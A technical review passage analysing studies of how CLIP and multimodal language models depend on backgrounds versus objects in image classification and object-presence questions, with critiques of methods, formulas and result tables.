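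Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance, estimates which regions of an image produce its similarity to a text. CLIP ViT-B/16 splits an image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and computes an embedding for each. It also keeps a summary embedding, which collects information from the patches and becomes the embedding of the whole image. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups similar patch embeddings into clusters $C_1,\dots,C_K$. With seven clusters, one might cover an animal's body, another the water and another the far bank.

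The next step measures the affinity without one cluster. In each layer of the model, every embedding is updated with a weighted average of the others, and the weights come from a softmax over attention scores $a_{ij}$. To block cluster $C_k$, Agarwal and colleagues set

$$a_{ij}=-\infty\quad\text{for every patch } j\in C_k$$

in every layer, which gives those patches a weight of zero. The pixels stay as they were, so there is no need to choose a fill colour. If $A$ is the original affinity and $A_k$ the affinity with cluster $k$ blocked, the cluster's importance is its share of the total drop:

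$$w_k=\frac{A-A_k}{\sum_{j}(A-A_j)}$$

Giving every patch the weight of its cluster produces a heat map.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the maps by replacing pixels with noise, most important first, and tracking accuracy on ImageNet. The faster accuracy falls, the smaller the area under the accuracy curve. The area was 0.18 for their method and 0.25 for Grad-ECLIP, the best of the earlier methods they tried, so the maps do identify regions that CLIP's accuracy depends on.

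To classify an error, they computed the map for the class that CLIP wrongly predicted and compared it with masks of the foreground and background. They made the masks with GroundedSAM, a tool that outlines whatever a text prompt names. If the map overlapped mainly with the background, they counted the error as background-driven. For the remaining errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the true and predicted classes look alike. If so, they counted the error as fine-grained confusion, such as mistaking a chimpanzee for a siamang, a kind of gibbon.

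### Shares of errors and shares of photographs

In this study, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors came to 6.23% in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, while fine-grained confusion came to 60.4% across both groups. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the backgrounds explain little of the difference between the groups.

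The paper does not state explicitly what these percentages are shares of. The 60.4% must be a share of the errors, because CLIP got fewer than half of the photographs wrong in either group. The background figures are presumably shares of the errors too, since they appear in the same chart of error sources. If so, background-driven errors affected 2.0% of all easy photographs (6.23% of 32.1%) and 3.4% of all hard ones.

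Background-driven errors make up nearly the same share of all errors in both groups, but the hard group has more errors, so a hard photograph was about 1.7 times as likely as an easy one to produce a background-driven error. Wang and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction. Its size still favours Agarwal and colleagues, because the increase of 1.4 points is only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in accuracy.

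The result relies on the masks. Agarwal and colleagues tested them against a segmented version of ImageNet and found an average intersection-over-union of 0.93, so the outlines were generally good. The more important issue is that the masks can include more than the labelled object. Agarwal and colleagues prompted GroundedSAM with the class name followed by "foreground objects", so that distracting objects such as a bucket would count as foreground. In CounterAnimal, the hard background for dung beetles, cicadas and whiptail lizards is "human", which at least for the beetles means a hand. If the hand led CLIP to the wrong class, the method could count the error as foreground-driven, even though Wang and colleagues label the hand as background.

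GPT-4o's part in the analysis is also limited because its prompt named the two classes but included no photograph. It could judge that jaguars and cheetahs look alike, but not whether the resemblance caused a particular mistake.

### New backgrounds for the same objects

Agarwal and colleagues also built a benchmark, COVAR, that changes one thing at a time. They chose 33 varied ImageNet classes, including slugs and submarines, with 50 photographs per class. They used an image-editing model, Emu2, to give each photograph 20 new backgrounds, such as a beach, a railway track and a living room, and instructed it to leave the subject intact. They then made 11 more versions of each of the resulting 33,000 pictures, for a total of 396,000: four with the object at different sizes, two from other viewpoints, two flips, a shift, a crop and a rotation.

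New backgrounds lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.78 points compared with the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. The share of errors driven by background was 15.6%, compared with 6.7% for CounterAnimal as a whole.

These figures are hard to reconcile. CLIP misclassified 47.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds, so background-driven errors affected about 7.5% of those pictures. But accuracy fell by almost 24 points after an edit that was supposed to change only the background. Even if none of the background-driven errors had existed before the edit, they would explain less than a third of the fall.

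One possible explanation is that Emu2 also altered the objects. An editing model generates new pixels, and small changes to a lizard's scales could affect whether a classifier can tell it from similar lizards. Agarwal and colleagues report no test of how well the editing preserved the objects, such as restoring the original background by the same process and measuring accuracy again. The other explanation is that their method misses most of the errors that a background causes. Both explanations could be true, and the second would also apply to the CounterAnimal result.

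Their own list of typical predictions shows how strongly backgrounds can influence a model. Averaged over all objects, the most common predictions on a railway track were locomotive, bullet train and freight car, although neither bullet trains nor freight cars are among the benchmark's 33 objects. The most common prediction was bullfrog in a swamp and Arabian camel in a desert.

Shrinking the object had the largest effect. Agarwal and colleagues placed each picture on a canvas up to eight times larger and had an image generator fill in the extra space. Accuracy for ViT-B/16 fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. For example, CLIP recognised an African elephant at its original size but called it a freight car when it appeared small on a railway track.

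At small sizes, the background may determine the model's answer only because the animal is too small to make out. If the factor of eight refers to width, the entire original picture occupies 28 of the 224 pixels across the model's input, which is less than the width of two patches.

The rise could also be partly an artefact of comparing overlaps. If a heat map covers the whole picture evenly, its intersection-over-union with a mask equals the fraction of the picture that the mask covers. With this uninformative map, the method would classify an error as foreground-driven if the object fills 60% of the picture and background-driven if it fills 10%. Wang and colleagues kept only photographs in which the animal fills most of the frame, so the same bias would lower the background-driven share on CounterAnimal. Running the method on random maps would show how large the bias is.

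### Differences among eighteen models

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models on COVAR, and the table shows eight of them. The "all pictures" column gives the background-driven share of errors multiplied by the error rate.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds (%) | Background-driven, of errors (%) | Background-driven, of all pictures (%) | Accuracy, object shrunk (%) | Background-driven, of errors, object shrunk (%) |
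|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 22.1 | 38.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 33.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 28.3 | 30.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 23.6 | 10.4 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7 | 14.2 | 6.3 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
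| CLIP ViT-H/14 (378 pixels), DFN-5B | 65.2 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 39.3 | 30.4 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32, WebLI | 54.8 | 36.0 | 16.3 | 25.6 | 45.7 |

ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, another filtered dataset, was the best model both on new backgrounds and with shrunken objects. The models lost between about 40% and 57% of their accuracy when the objects shrank. Fine-grained confusions outnumbered background-driven errors in all but one of the 18 models when objects were at their original size, but background-driven errors were more common in 14 of them after the objects shrank.

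Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the share of errors driven by the background that size alone does not make a model robust. Among OpenAI's three models in the table, this share rises with size, from 14.0% to 17.1%. But larger models also make fewer errors of other kinds, which raises the share even if the number of background-driven errors stays the same. The three models make background-driven errors on 7.3% to 7.5% of all pictures, so size neither helped nor hurt them on this measure.

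The evidence on training data and patch size is mixed. Curated data had only a small advantage among ViT-L/14 models, where the background-driven share was 15.7% for DataComp-1B and 16.9% for LAION-2B. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend smaller patches, and among models trained on DataComp-1B, the share was far lower with 16-pixel patches than with 32-pixel ones. Of OpenAI's two ViT-B models, however, the one with smaller patches did slightly worse on new backgrounds, though it did better on shrunken objects.

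### When a background decides between similar animals

The method identifies only which region produced the image's similarity to the predicted class. This could explain why it found so few background-driven errors. A classifier's answer depends on the difference between that class's score and the scores of other classes, and the region that supplies most of a score may supply none of the difference.

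Suppose a photograph shows a jaguar on open grassland, and each affinity is the sum of a baseline of 0.08, a part due to the animal, and a part due to the grass.

| Text | Animal | Grass | Affinity | Affinity without the grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a jaguar" | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| "a photo of a cheetah" | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

CLIP classifies the image as "cheetah". Blocking the animal lowers the affinity for "cheetah" by 0.14 and blocking the grass lowers it by 0.05, so the animal gets 74% of the weight in the heat map. Agarwal and colleagues' procedure would record a foreground-driven error, and GPT-4o would presumably classify it as fine-grained confusion because the two cats look alike. These descriptions are accurate, but CLIP would have classified the image correctly without the grass.

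As with the zebra and the horse, what the two animals have in common cancels in the margin between the true class and the predicted one. The animal favours "jaguar" by only 0.01, while the grass favours "cheetah" by 0.02. One would expect backgrounds to matter most for similar species like these. Fine-grained confusion and reliance on the background can therefore both explain the same error, and the 60.4% may include many errors that a different background would have prevented.

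The method could be adapted to find background-driven errors. One would measure how blocking each cluster changes the margin, rather than the affinity with one text. An error would count as background-driven if blocking the background turned the margin positive.

Neither side's main evidence measures the effect of backgrounds on its own. Wang and colleagues' accuracy gap also includes any difference between the animals in the easy and hard groups, and Agarwal and colleagues' count leaves out errors in which the background decided between labels with similar scores. Agarwal and colleagues are still right to criticize the accuracy gap, because it overstates the effect of backgrounds if the hard groups contain animals that are harder to recognize. The foxes and ptarmigans suggest that some do.

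### Removing and exchanging the backgrounds

Before Agarwal and colleagues' paper, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, they removed the backgrounds from CounterAnimal's photographs. They used a segmentation model to outline every object. For each outline, they greyed out everything else, cropped the picture to the object and enlarged it. They then kept the version that gave the true class the highest probability. If backgrounds caused the whole gap, removing them should have closed it.

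For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, so backgrounds seem to explain up to about 43% of it. The gap stayed at around 10 points for ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B and around 6 points for ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be about 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than their backgrounds.

Using the true class to select an outline seems to have made little difference in practice, although it could favour a patch of snow over the polar bear. In a sample of 100 Waterbirds pictures, only five of the selected outlines showed something other than the bird. When outlines were selected by the confidence of several models instead, without the true label, the CounterAnimal gap was 8.8 points, compared with 8.5 with the label.

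The quality of the outlines matters more. With a weaker segmentation method, the remaining gap was 12.7 points. Even the better method may outline an animal among branches less accurately than one against the sky, and such errors would leave part of the gap in place whatever its cause. Cropping has the opposite effect because it makes all the animals about the same size, which would remove any part of the gap that came from smaller animals in the hard group. The 6.5-point reduction is therefore an estimate of the combined effect of background and size.

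Exchanging backgrounds between the groups would separate the causes better. One would cut out animals from the easy and hard photographs, with outlines that people have checked, and place each on an empty scene of both types at its original size and position. Animals on their usual type of scene would be cut out and pasted in the same way, so that any damage from pasting affects all the pictures equally. Let $\mathrm{acc}_{eh}$ be the accuracy for animals from the easy group on hard backgrounds, and so on for the other three combinations. The effects of background and animal are then

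$$E_b=\tfrac12\big[(\mathrm{acc}_{ee}-\mathrm{acc}_{eh})+(\mathrm{acc}_{he}-\mathrm{acc}_{hh})\big]$$

$$E_a=\tfrac12\big[(\mathrm{acc}_{ee}-\mathrm{acc}_{he})+(\mathrm{acc}_{eh}-\mathrm{acc}_{hh})\big]$$

and they add up to the whole gap, $\mathrm{acc}_{ee}-\mathrm{acc}_{hh}$. With invented accuracies of 80% for easy animals on easy backgrounds, 72% for easy animals on hard ones, 70% for hard animals on easy ones and 60% for hard animals on hard ones, the background accounts for 9 of the 20 points and the animals for 11.

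None of the three papers reports this experiment. It would also need new groups, chosen by how common each background is in the training data. If the groups were chosen by a model's accuracy, the hard group would again consist of animals that some model had failed to recognise. The results for single classes might be the most informative. If the Arctic fox is hard to recognise because of its summer coat, moving it from grass to snow should help little. A polar bear's coat does not change colour in summer, so if grass misleads CLIP, the same move should bring CLIP's accuracy on polar bears close to its accuracy on those already on snow.

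## Recognition from the object alone and from the background alone

Some researchers have removed the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs or, unlike the CounterAnimal studies, exchanged them between photographs. They measured how often a model still named the object correctly when only the object or only its background remained. CLIP recognises most objects without their backgrounds, and in one test it named about a fifth of them from the backgrounds alone.

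### ImageNet-9

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2017), Zhu, Xie and Yuille covered the objects in ImageNet photographs with black rectangles. AlexNet, an early image classifier, still classified a small but meaningful share of the pictures correctly. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and made seven edited versions of them. For most versions, they found the object's outline with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its background. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that they trained on unedited pictures of the nine classes. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

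| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | kept | kept | 96.3 |
| Mixed-Same | kept | from another picture of the same class | 89.9 |
| Only-FG | kept | black | 84.1 |
| Mixed-Rand | kept | from a picture of a random class | 75.6 |
| Mixed-Next | kept | from a picture of the next class in the list | 71.2 |
| No-FG | black silhouette | kept | 55.8 |
| Only-BG-T | rectangle filled with strips of background | kept | 43.6 |
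| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | kept | 34.0 |

Even replacing the background with one from the same class (Mixed-Same) lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. Some of this loss probably comes from the editing, which leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, so comparing random backgrounds with the original pictures would overstate the effect of context. Xiao and colleagues instead compared random backgrounds with Mixed-Same, because its pictures have the same flaws, and found a gap of 14.3 points. The gap was only 6.0 points for a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Finer classes and more training pictures explained little of the difference between the two models.

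Black backgrounds reduced accuracy less than random ones did. Both remove helpful evidence, but a random background usually also adds evidence for a wrong class. Object-only accuracy therefore measures how well a model performs without context, and it may overestimate how well the model performs when the context is misleading.

Accuracy with the object hidden depended on how the researchers covered it. A silhouette reveals the object's shape and leaves more of the background visible than a rectangle does, but even a rectangle reveals the object's size. A model trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on the two versions with rectangular covers, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

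Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to score higher on backgrounds alone and to lose less accuracy when the background was random. A model that scores high on backgrounds alone can use the background but does not necessarily need it.

### Masking the object or the background for CLIP

ImageNet-9 appeared before CLIP. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) later applied both removal tests to seven zero-shot CLIP models, using 5,505 ImageNet photographs from 582 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

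| CLIP model | Full picture | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.06 | 54.76 | 15.84 |
| ResNet-101 | 73.95 | 58.89 | 17.74 |
| ResNet-50x4 | 77.87 | 64.86 | 18.47 |
| ResNet-50x16 | 83.25 | 70.80 | 20.67 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.56 | 59.47 | 17.72 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.56 | 69.42 | 21.28 |
| ViT-L/14 | 88.61 | 79.12 | 28.99 |
| Average | 79.12 | 65.33 | 20.10 |

Masking the background lowered scores by 13.8 points on average, and masking the object lowered them by 59. ViT-L/14 dropped the least without the background (9.5 points) and also scored highest on the background alone. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern among ImageNet classifiers.

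The choice of photographs probably makes CLIP look less dependent on context than it is. Malik and colleagues started with 30,000 photographs that ImageNet-trained classifiers usually get right. They discarded those in which the object and background were hard to separate, such as photographs of mountain tents, and those in which their segmentation model outlined the object badly. This leaves few small or half-hidden objects, for which context should matter most.

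They also used an image generator to create new backgrounds around the objects, then masked the objects and tested the new backgrounds alone. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Background | Object and background (%) | Background only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.12 | 20.10 |
| Generated from the class name | 82.92 | 34.59 |
| Generated from a caption of the picture | 72.22 | 24.62 |
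| Generated, vivid colours | 61.18 | 6.34 |
| Generated, textures | 59.79 | 5.98 |

Backgrounds generated from the class name were much easier to classify than the originals. The generator had probably painted parts of the object, or more objects of the same kind, into the background. Malik and colleagues saw it extend small objects in this way. The rise in full-picture accuracy to 82.92% is therefore poor evidence that a typical background helps. COVAR's generated backgrounds have a related problem, because the editing model may have altered the objects themselves.

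With the object masked, CLIP scored about 6% on colourful or textured backgrounds, against 0.1% for guessing, although such backgrounds should carry almost no information about the class. The masked area keeps the object's outline, which may explain this result and may also contribute to the 20.10% on the original backgrounds. The colour and texture figures come from the least favourable of four prompts for the image generator. With the most favourable prompts, accuracy on the full picture was 65.5% and 66.7%, about the same as with the background masked.

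Describing the background in the class texts recovered much of the accuracy lost on colourful backgrounds. These backgrounds lowered the accuracy of a large EVA-CLIP model, a later variant of CLIP, from 95.84% to 88.33%. Class texts such as "a photo of a fish in the vivid colorful background" raised it to 92.95%. An and colleagues found a less clear gain on Waterbirds, where naming the background helped one encoder and hurt another. Malik and colleagues take the recovery on colourful backgrounds as evidence that the generator had not added objects of other classes. It also suggests that the embeddings still held enough information to identify many of the objects the model had misclassified.

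### ImageNet-OOC1k

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig introduced a newer dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, whose background-only pictures have no silhouettes. They used inpainting to replace each object with content that fits the scene, taking masks from ImageNet-S, which outlines the objects in ImageNet's validation photographs. For each picture, they chose by hand which region to remove, repeated the inpainting if necessary, and kept the result only if it passed a visual check. Of the resulting 1,137 empty scenes, 558 show nature, 533 show places such as roads, tables and halls, and 46 fit neither group.

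They also cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes. For the object-only test, they placed objects on plain black, plain white, or random noise with a mix of coarse and fine detail like that of natural images. They tested CLIP ViT-B/16 and 34 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels.

Removing the background lowered top-1 accuracy (the share of pictures for which the model's first choice is correct) by about 12 to 16 points. The three neutral backgrounds gave similar results, so the loss is unlikely to come from any particular one, but all three leave the same cut edges around the object, which could also contribute. Malik and colleagues found a loss of 12.1 points for the same CLIP encoder, which is at the low end of this range.

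Six representative models, including CLIP, identified the correct class from the background alone 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Among all 35 models, top-five accuracy on the empty scenes reached about 40%. The BEiT and ConvNeXt families, both ImageNet classifiers, did best. CLIP and the older convolutional networks did worse, though still better than chance.

CLIP's lower score does not show that it relies less on backgrounds. The other models were trained on photographs from the same collection as the test scenes, so they had more opportunity to learn which surroundings go with which ImageNet label. CLIP was also less accurate than the others when the objects were present. Some answers counted as errors are good descriptions of the picture. Bersch and colleagues found that models sometimes answered with ImageNet classes such as "seashore" and "valley" for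 empty coasts and mountains.

### Distance between an object and a scene

ImageNet-9 has backgrounds from the same class or from another class, with nothing in between. Bersch and colleagues wanted a graded measure of how badly an object and a scene fit together, and they derived one from the weights of ImageNet classifiers. The last layer of such a classifier has a list of weights $u_i$ for each class $i$, and it scores an image by the inner product of these weights with the image's embedding. Classes with similar weights therefore get high scores on similar pictures. For classifier $m$, the distance between classes $i$ and $j$ is

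$$D^{(m)}_{ij}=1-\cos\big(u^{(m)}_i,\,u^{(m)}_j\big)$$

Distances from different classifiers have different typical sizes. Bersch and colleagues therefore subtracted each classifier's mean $\mu_m$, divided by its standard deviation $\sigma_m$, and averaged over ten classifiers:

$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{D^{(m)}_{ij}-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

They then rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. The distance between an object and a scene is the distance between the object's class and the class of the scene's original object. If the scene originally contained a hen, a duck would be close to the scene and a television far away.

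The measure also applies to errors on empty scenes, where about 25% of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the true one. When the researchers shuffled the true classes among the scenes but kept the models' answers, the figure fell to 2.9%, so wrong answers were close to the true class about nine times as often as chance would predict. CLIP had the lowest share of any family, 19.8%, and BEiT the highest, 28.5%. A background thus tends to indicate a group of similar classes even when it can't identify the right one, as an empty lake suggests a water bird but not which kind.

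Part of this clustering may come from how the distance is computed. The ten classifiers learned their weights from whole photographs, so two classes can be close because the objects look alike or because they appear in the same places. If ducks and grebes are close partly because both appear on lakes, an empty lake will favour classes near the true one. The finding can still be true, but "semantic distance" would then partly measure shared surroundings.

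### Objects in unsuitable scenes

For the main experiment, Bersch and colleagues pasted objects from all 918 classes into 260 of the scenes, making 953,862 pictures. Averaged over all the scenes, accuracy fell steadily with distance for all 35 models. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the 25 most distant classes than for the 25 closest. CLIP followed the same trend despite being trained on captions.

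Pasting lowers accuracy even when the object suits the scene, so pasted pictures were compared only with one another. Distant pairings could still happen to contain smaller or worse cut-outs, but size, position and 16 related properties hardly varied with distance (the largest correlation was 0.027). Allowing for the difficulty of each cut-out mattered more. With this and the other controls, the average fall in accuracy shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9, so about a third of it came from objects that were harder to recognise in any scene. A further correction for visible edges, on a separate sample, made almost no difference.

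The classifiers that supplied the distances do not account for the trend either. Accuracy fell by an average of 13.3 points for models from families outside that group, compared with 15.4 for those inside it. But the definition of distance does matter. When the distances came from the weights of new classifiers, trained on top of models that had learned without labels, accuracy fell by 8 to 12 points. When Bersch and colleagues used distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by category, accuracy first fell and then rose. With distances between CLIP's text embeddings of the class names, most models' accuracy also recovered at the largest distances, but CLIP's still declined overall. That decline makes sense if a background causes errors by matching the text of a wrong class, since CLIP compares the picture with those texts.

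The decline is an average over scenes. Using five ImageNet classifiers, Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall with distance in 184 of the 260 scenes and to rise in the other 76. The strongest falls were mostly in natural scenes, and rises were more common in human-made ones. They left CLIP out of this analysis because it was less accurate on the pasted pictures.

They suggest that a wider range of objects is plausible in a street or a living room than in a forest. That could explain why distance matters less there, but not why accuracy would rise. Accuracy might rise because a scene that suits an object also suits the classes most easily confused with it. A kitchen may favour "frying pan", but if it favours "wok" just as much, it does not help to tell them apart. If the object is a zebra, the kitchen does not favour any class easily confused with it.

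Bersch and colleagues also examined a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet's labels, a different model from CLIP's ViT-B/16, by applying its final classifier to each of the 196 patches as well as to the whole picture. In 14.1% of the pasted pictures, at least 20 patches gave the correct class but the model's overall answer was wrong. In these cases the correct class was nearly always among the model's top five answers, and usually second. A rule that sometimes swapped the top two answers raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but the researchers had tuned it on the same pictures. On four other transformers it added only 0.9 to 1.9 points. These results suggest that some errors arise when the model combines information from different patches. However, most of the decline with distance came from pictures in which few or no patches gave the correct class. Nobody ran this analysis on CLIP, which has no final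 layer of class weights to apply to the patches.

### Accuracy and affinity on the same pictures

CLIP's accuracy depends far more on the object than on the background. With the default prompts on Hard ImageNet, affinity depended more on the background. It fell by 1.9% when Li and colleagues removed the object and by 31.1% when they removed the background. The unusual classes in Hard ImageNet explain some of this contrast, but accuracy and affinity can disagree even on the same pictures. The following affinities are invented.

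| Picture | "an image of an otter" | "an image of a beaver" | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter on a riverbank | 0.30 | 0.27 | otter |
| Background removed | 0.24 | 0.20 | otter |
| Otter removed | 0.28 | 0.29 | beaver |

Removing the riverbank lowers the affinity with "otter" by 20%, while removing the otter lowers it by only 7%, so this score appears to depend mostly on the background. But the prediction stays the same without the riverbank and changes to another name without the otter. The riverbank raises the affinity with both names by similar amounts, and the animal determines which is higher. The clustering of errors on ImageNet-OOC1k suggests that this is common, because real backgrounds tend to support a group of similar classes.

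Accuracy also stays the same under any change in the scores, however large, that leaves the correct class in first place. Schiappa, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models*, give a real example of the two measures diverging. They used photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with outlines for 80 kinds of object, and replaced everything outside the objects with black, grey, noise or an unrelated scene. They measured mean average precision, which is high when the objects that are present score above those that are absent, and the average change in the model's scores for the object names.

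| CLIP model | Precision, original (%) | Precision, background replaced (%) | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 68.77 | 61.10 | 5.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.97 | 65.15 | 3.28 |
| ViT-L/14 | 70.98 | 68.99 | 2.12 |
| ViT-L/14, larger input | 71.05 | 71.50 | 1.22 |

The formula uses CLIP's raw outputs, which are affinities multiplied by about 100, so a fall of 1.22 probably corresponds to a fall of about 0.012 in affinity. Scores and precision both fell for three of the four models, so affinity and accuracy often agree on the direction of an effect. For the last model, the scores fell while precision rose slightly.

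Removing context can even improve recognition. In a second COCO test, Schiappa and colleagues removed all but one object, and CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on the remaining object rose from 51.12% to 60.30%. They label the starting pictures as originals, but accuracy on them varies with the fill, so the background had probably already been removed and the gain came from removing the other objects. COCO photographs often contain several unrelated things, whereas an ImageNet photograph usually centres on the labelled object. In a crowded picture, much of what lies outside the object's mask reduces the object's influence on the embedding, which may be why removing the surroundings helps on COCO and hurts on ImageNet.

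## The same tests on models that answer in words

A multimodal language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. Like CLIP, it can classify a photograph without training for the task, but it does not return a similarity score for each class. The removal tests therefore count answers, such as how often a model still reports skis after someone has removed them from the picture.

### From a picture to an answer

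Many of these models have three parts. A vision encoder computes an embedding for each patch of the picture, a small network converts these embeddings into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the question. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) describe two examples, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*. LLaVA-1.5's encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14, and InternVL3.5's was trained similarly. CLIP compares a single summary embedding of the picture with the text, whereas the language model receives embeddings from all over the picture. It can therefore use details that the summary loses, but the encoder may already have mixed object and background in those embeddings.

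The language model gives every possible next word a probability and usually outputs the most probable one. The studies below count answers instead of measuring the probability of "yes". Counting misses changes in probability that are too small to change the answer, just as accuracy does for CLIP.

A yes/no test needs two rates:

$$\mathrm{PA}=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{object present}),\qquad \mathrm{HR}=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{object absent})$$

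PA is perception accuracy, and HR is the hallucination rate, the rate of false reports. Both are needed because a model that always answered "yes" would have a perfect PA.

The form of the question also affects how often models report absent objects. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used inpainting to remove an object from COCO photographs that contained only one of its kind. When asked whether the object was there, two LLaVA-1.5 models and InternVL3.5 8B falsely reported it in 56% to 70% of cases. When asked to list everything in the picture from COCO's categories, they falsely included it in 27% to 45%. Traces left by the inpainting may explain some of these errors, but both questions used the same pictures. Asking "Is there a ski?" resembles checking whether one affinity exceeds a threshold, without comparing it with the affinities for other classes.

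### Removing the object's patches

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) removed the object by deleting its patches before the vision encoder processed the picture, instead of painting over it. They then asked whether the object was there. They compared photographs in which something that usually appears with the object was prominent with photographs in which it was faint or missing. The table gives the percentage of false reports that the object was present. The last column is for completely black pictures, with questions about the Hard ImageNet classes.

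| Model | Hard ImageNet, strong cue | Hard ImageNet, weak cue | COCO, strong cue | COCO, weak cue | Black picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.2 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 15.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.2 | 31.5 | 20.4 | 34.8 | 15.1 | 4.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 45.7 | 34.6 | 40.0 | 16.4 | 0.0 |

The black pictures measure how often the models answer "yes" with no evidence, much as baseline affinity does for CLIP. They do so too rarely to explain the rates in the other columns. Deleting the object from a Hard ImageNet picture leaves most of its conspicuous surroundings in place, which makes the high rates for weak cues on that dataset less surprising.

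Covering the object in black instead of deleting its patches gave similar rates of false reports for Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.6, but raised Llama-3.2's rate from 31.5% to 44.0% for strong cues. Evidently, a silhouette can add to some models' false reports. When asked whether anything was wrong with a picture of a blacked-out howler monkey, Qwen2-VL described an animal's silhouette floating in the air. It reported nothing wrong when the patches were deleted.

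Schaumlöffel and colleagues intervened after the encoder. They selected 2,248 objects that all three of their models detected in the original photograph and failed to detect after inpainting. They then replaced the embeddings of the object's patches with an average embedding and asked the models to list the objects in the image. The share of objects correctly listed fell from 58% to 19% for the smaller LLaVA-1.5, from 65% to 31% for the larger one, and from 83% to 33% for InternVL3.5. Replacing about as many random patches lowered the share by less than two points.

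These answers clearly depend on the object, but the study had excluded photographs in which context was enough for a "yes". It therefore does not contradict the high rates of false reports in the table. The models may still have listed some objects partly because the encoder spreads information between patches. Also replacing a two-patch border around the object lowered the three figures to 11%, 13% and 21%, though this removed more of the context too.

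### Cues in unedited photographs

In their main experiment, Hosseini and colleagues compare different photographs instead of editing them. For each object, they use GPT-4 to list up to 32 cues, which are things that often appear with the object, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector ranks the photographs by how clearly they show each cue. They then question a model about the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, using three wordings of the question, and keep the cue that makes the most difference to the answers. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers on COCO.

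| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

"Object only" here means that the photograph lacks the cue, though it may still have a background. Qwen3.5, the newest model in the comparison (February 2026), did better than Qwen2-VL on COCO but made more false reports on ImageNet photographs with a cue (18.8% against 12.1%). Each model has its own set of cues, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. A 9-billion-parameter model is also a poor guide to the largest current ones.

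Keeping the cue with the largest effect exaggerates the gaps. Hosseini and colleagues checked this by ranking the photographs at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap. On COCO, the random rankings gave average gaps in perception accuracy of 8 to 11 points for four of the models, while the real cues gave 15 to 20. For Qwen2-VL on Hard ImageNet, the two gaps were almost equal, at 5.3 and 5.9 points. A ranking fixed in advance avoids the problem. Moayeri and colleagues' original ranking of the Hard ImageNet photographs gave gaps of 5.8 to 12.1 points, which is probably a fairer estimate for those classes.

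The evidence on false reports is stronger. In an existing collection of ImageNet photographs that show a cue without its object, four models reported the object in 3% to 13% of cases, compared with 0.3% to 2.2% in random photographs. Nobody had chosen the cues to suit these models. The cue photographs still differ from the random ones in more than the cue. Wang and colleagues also found that LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 were less accurate on CounterAnimal's hard photographs, but that dataset has the same weakness.

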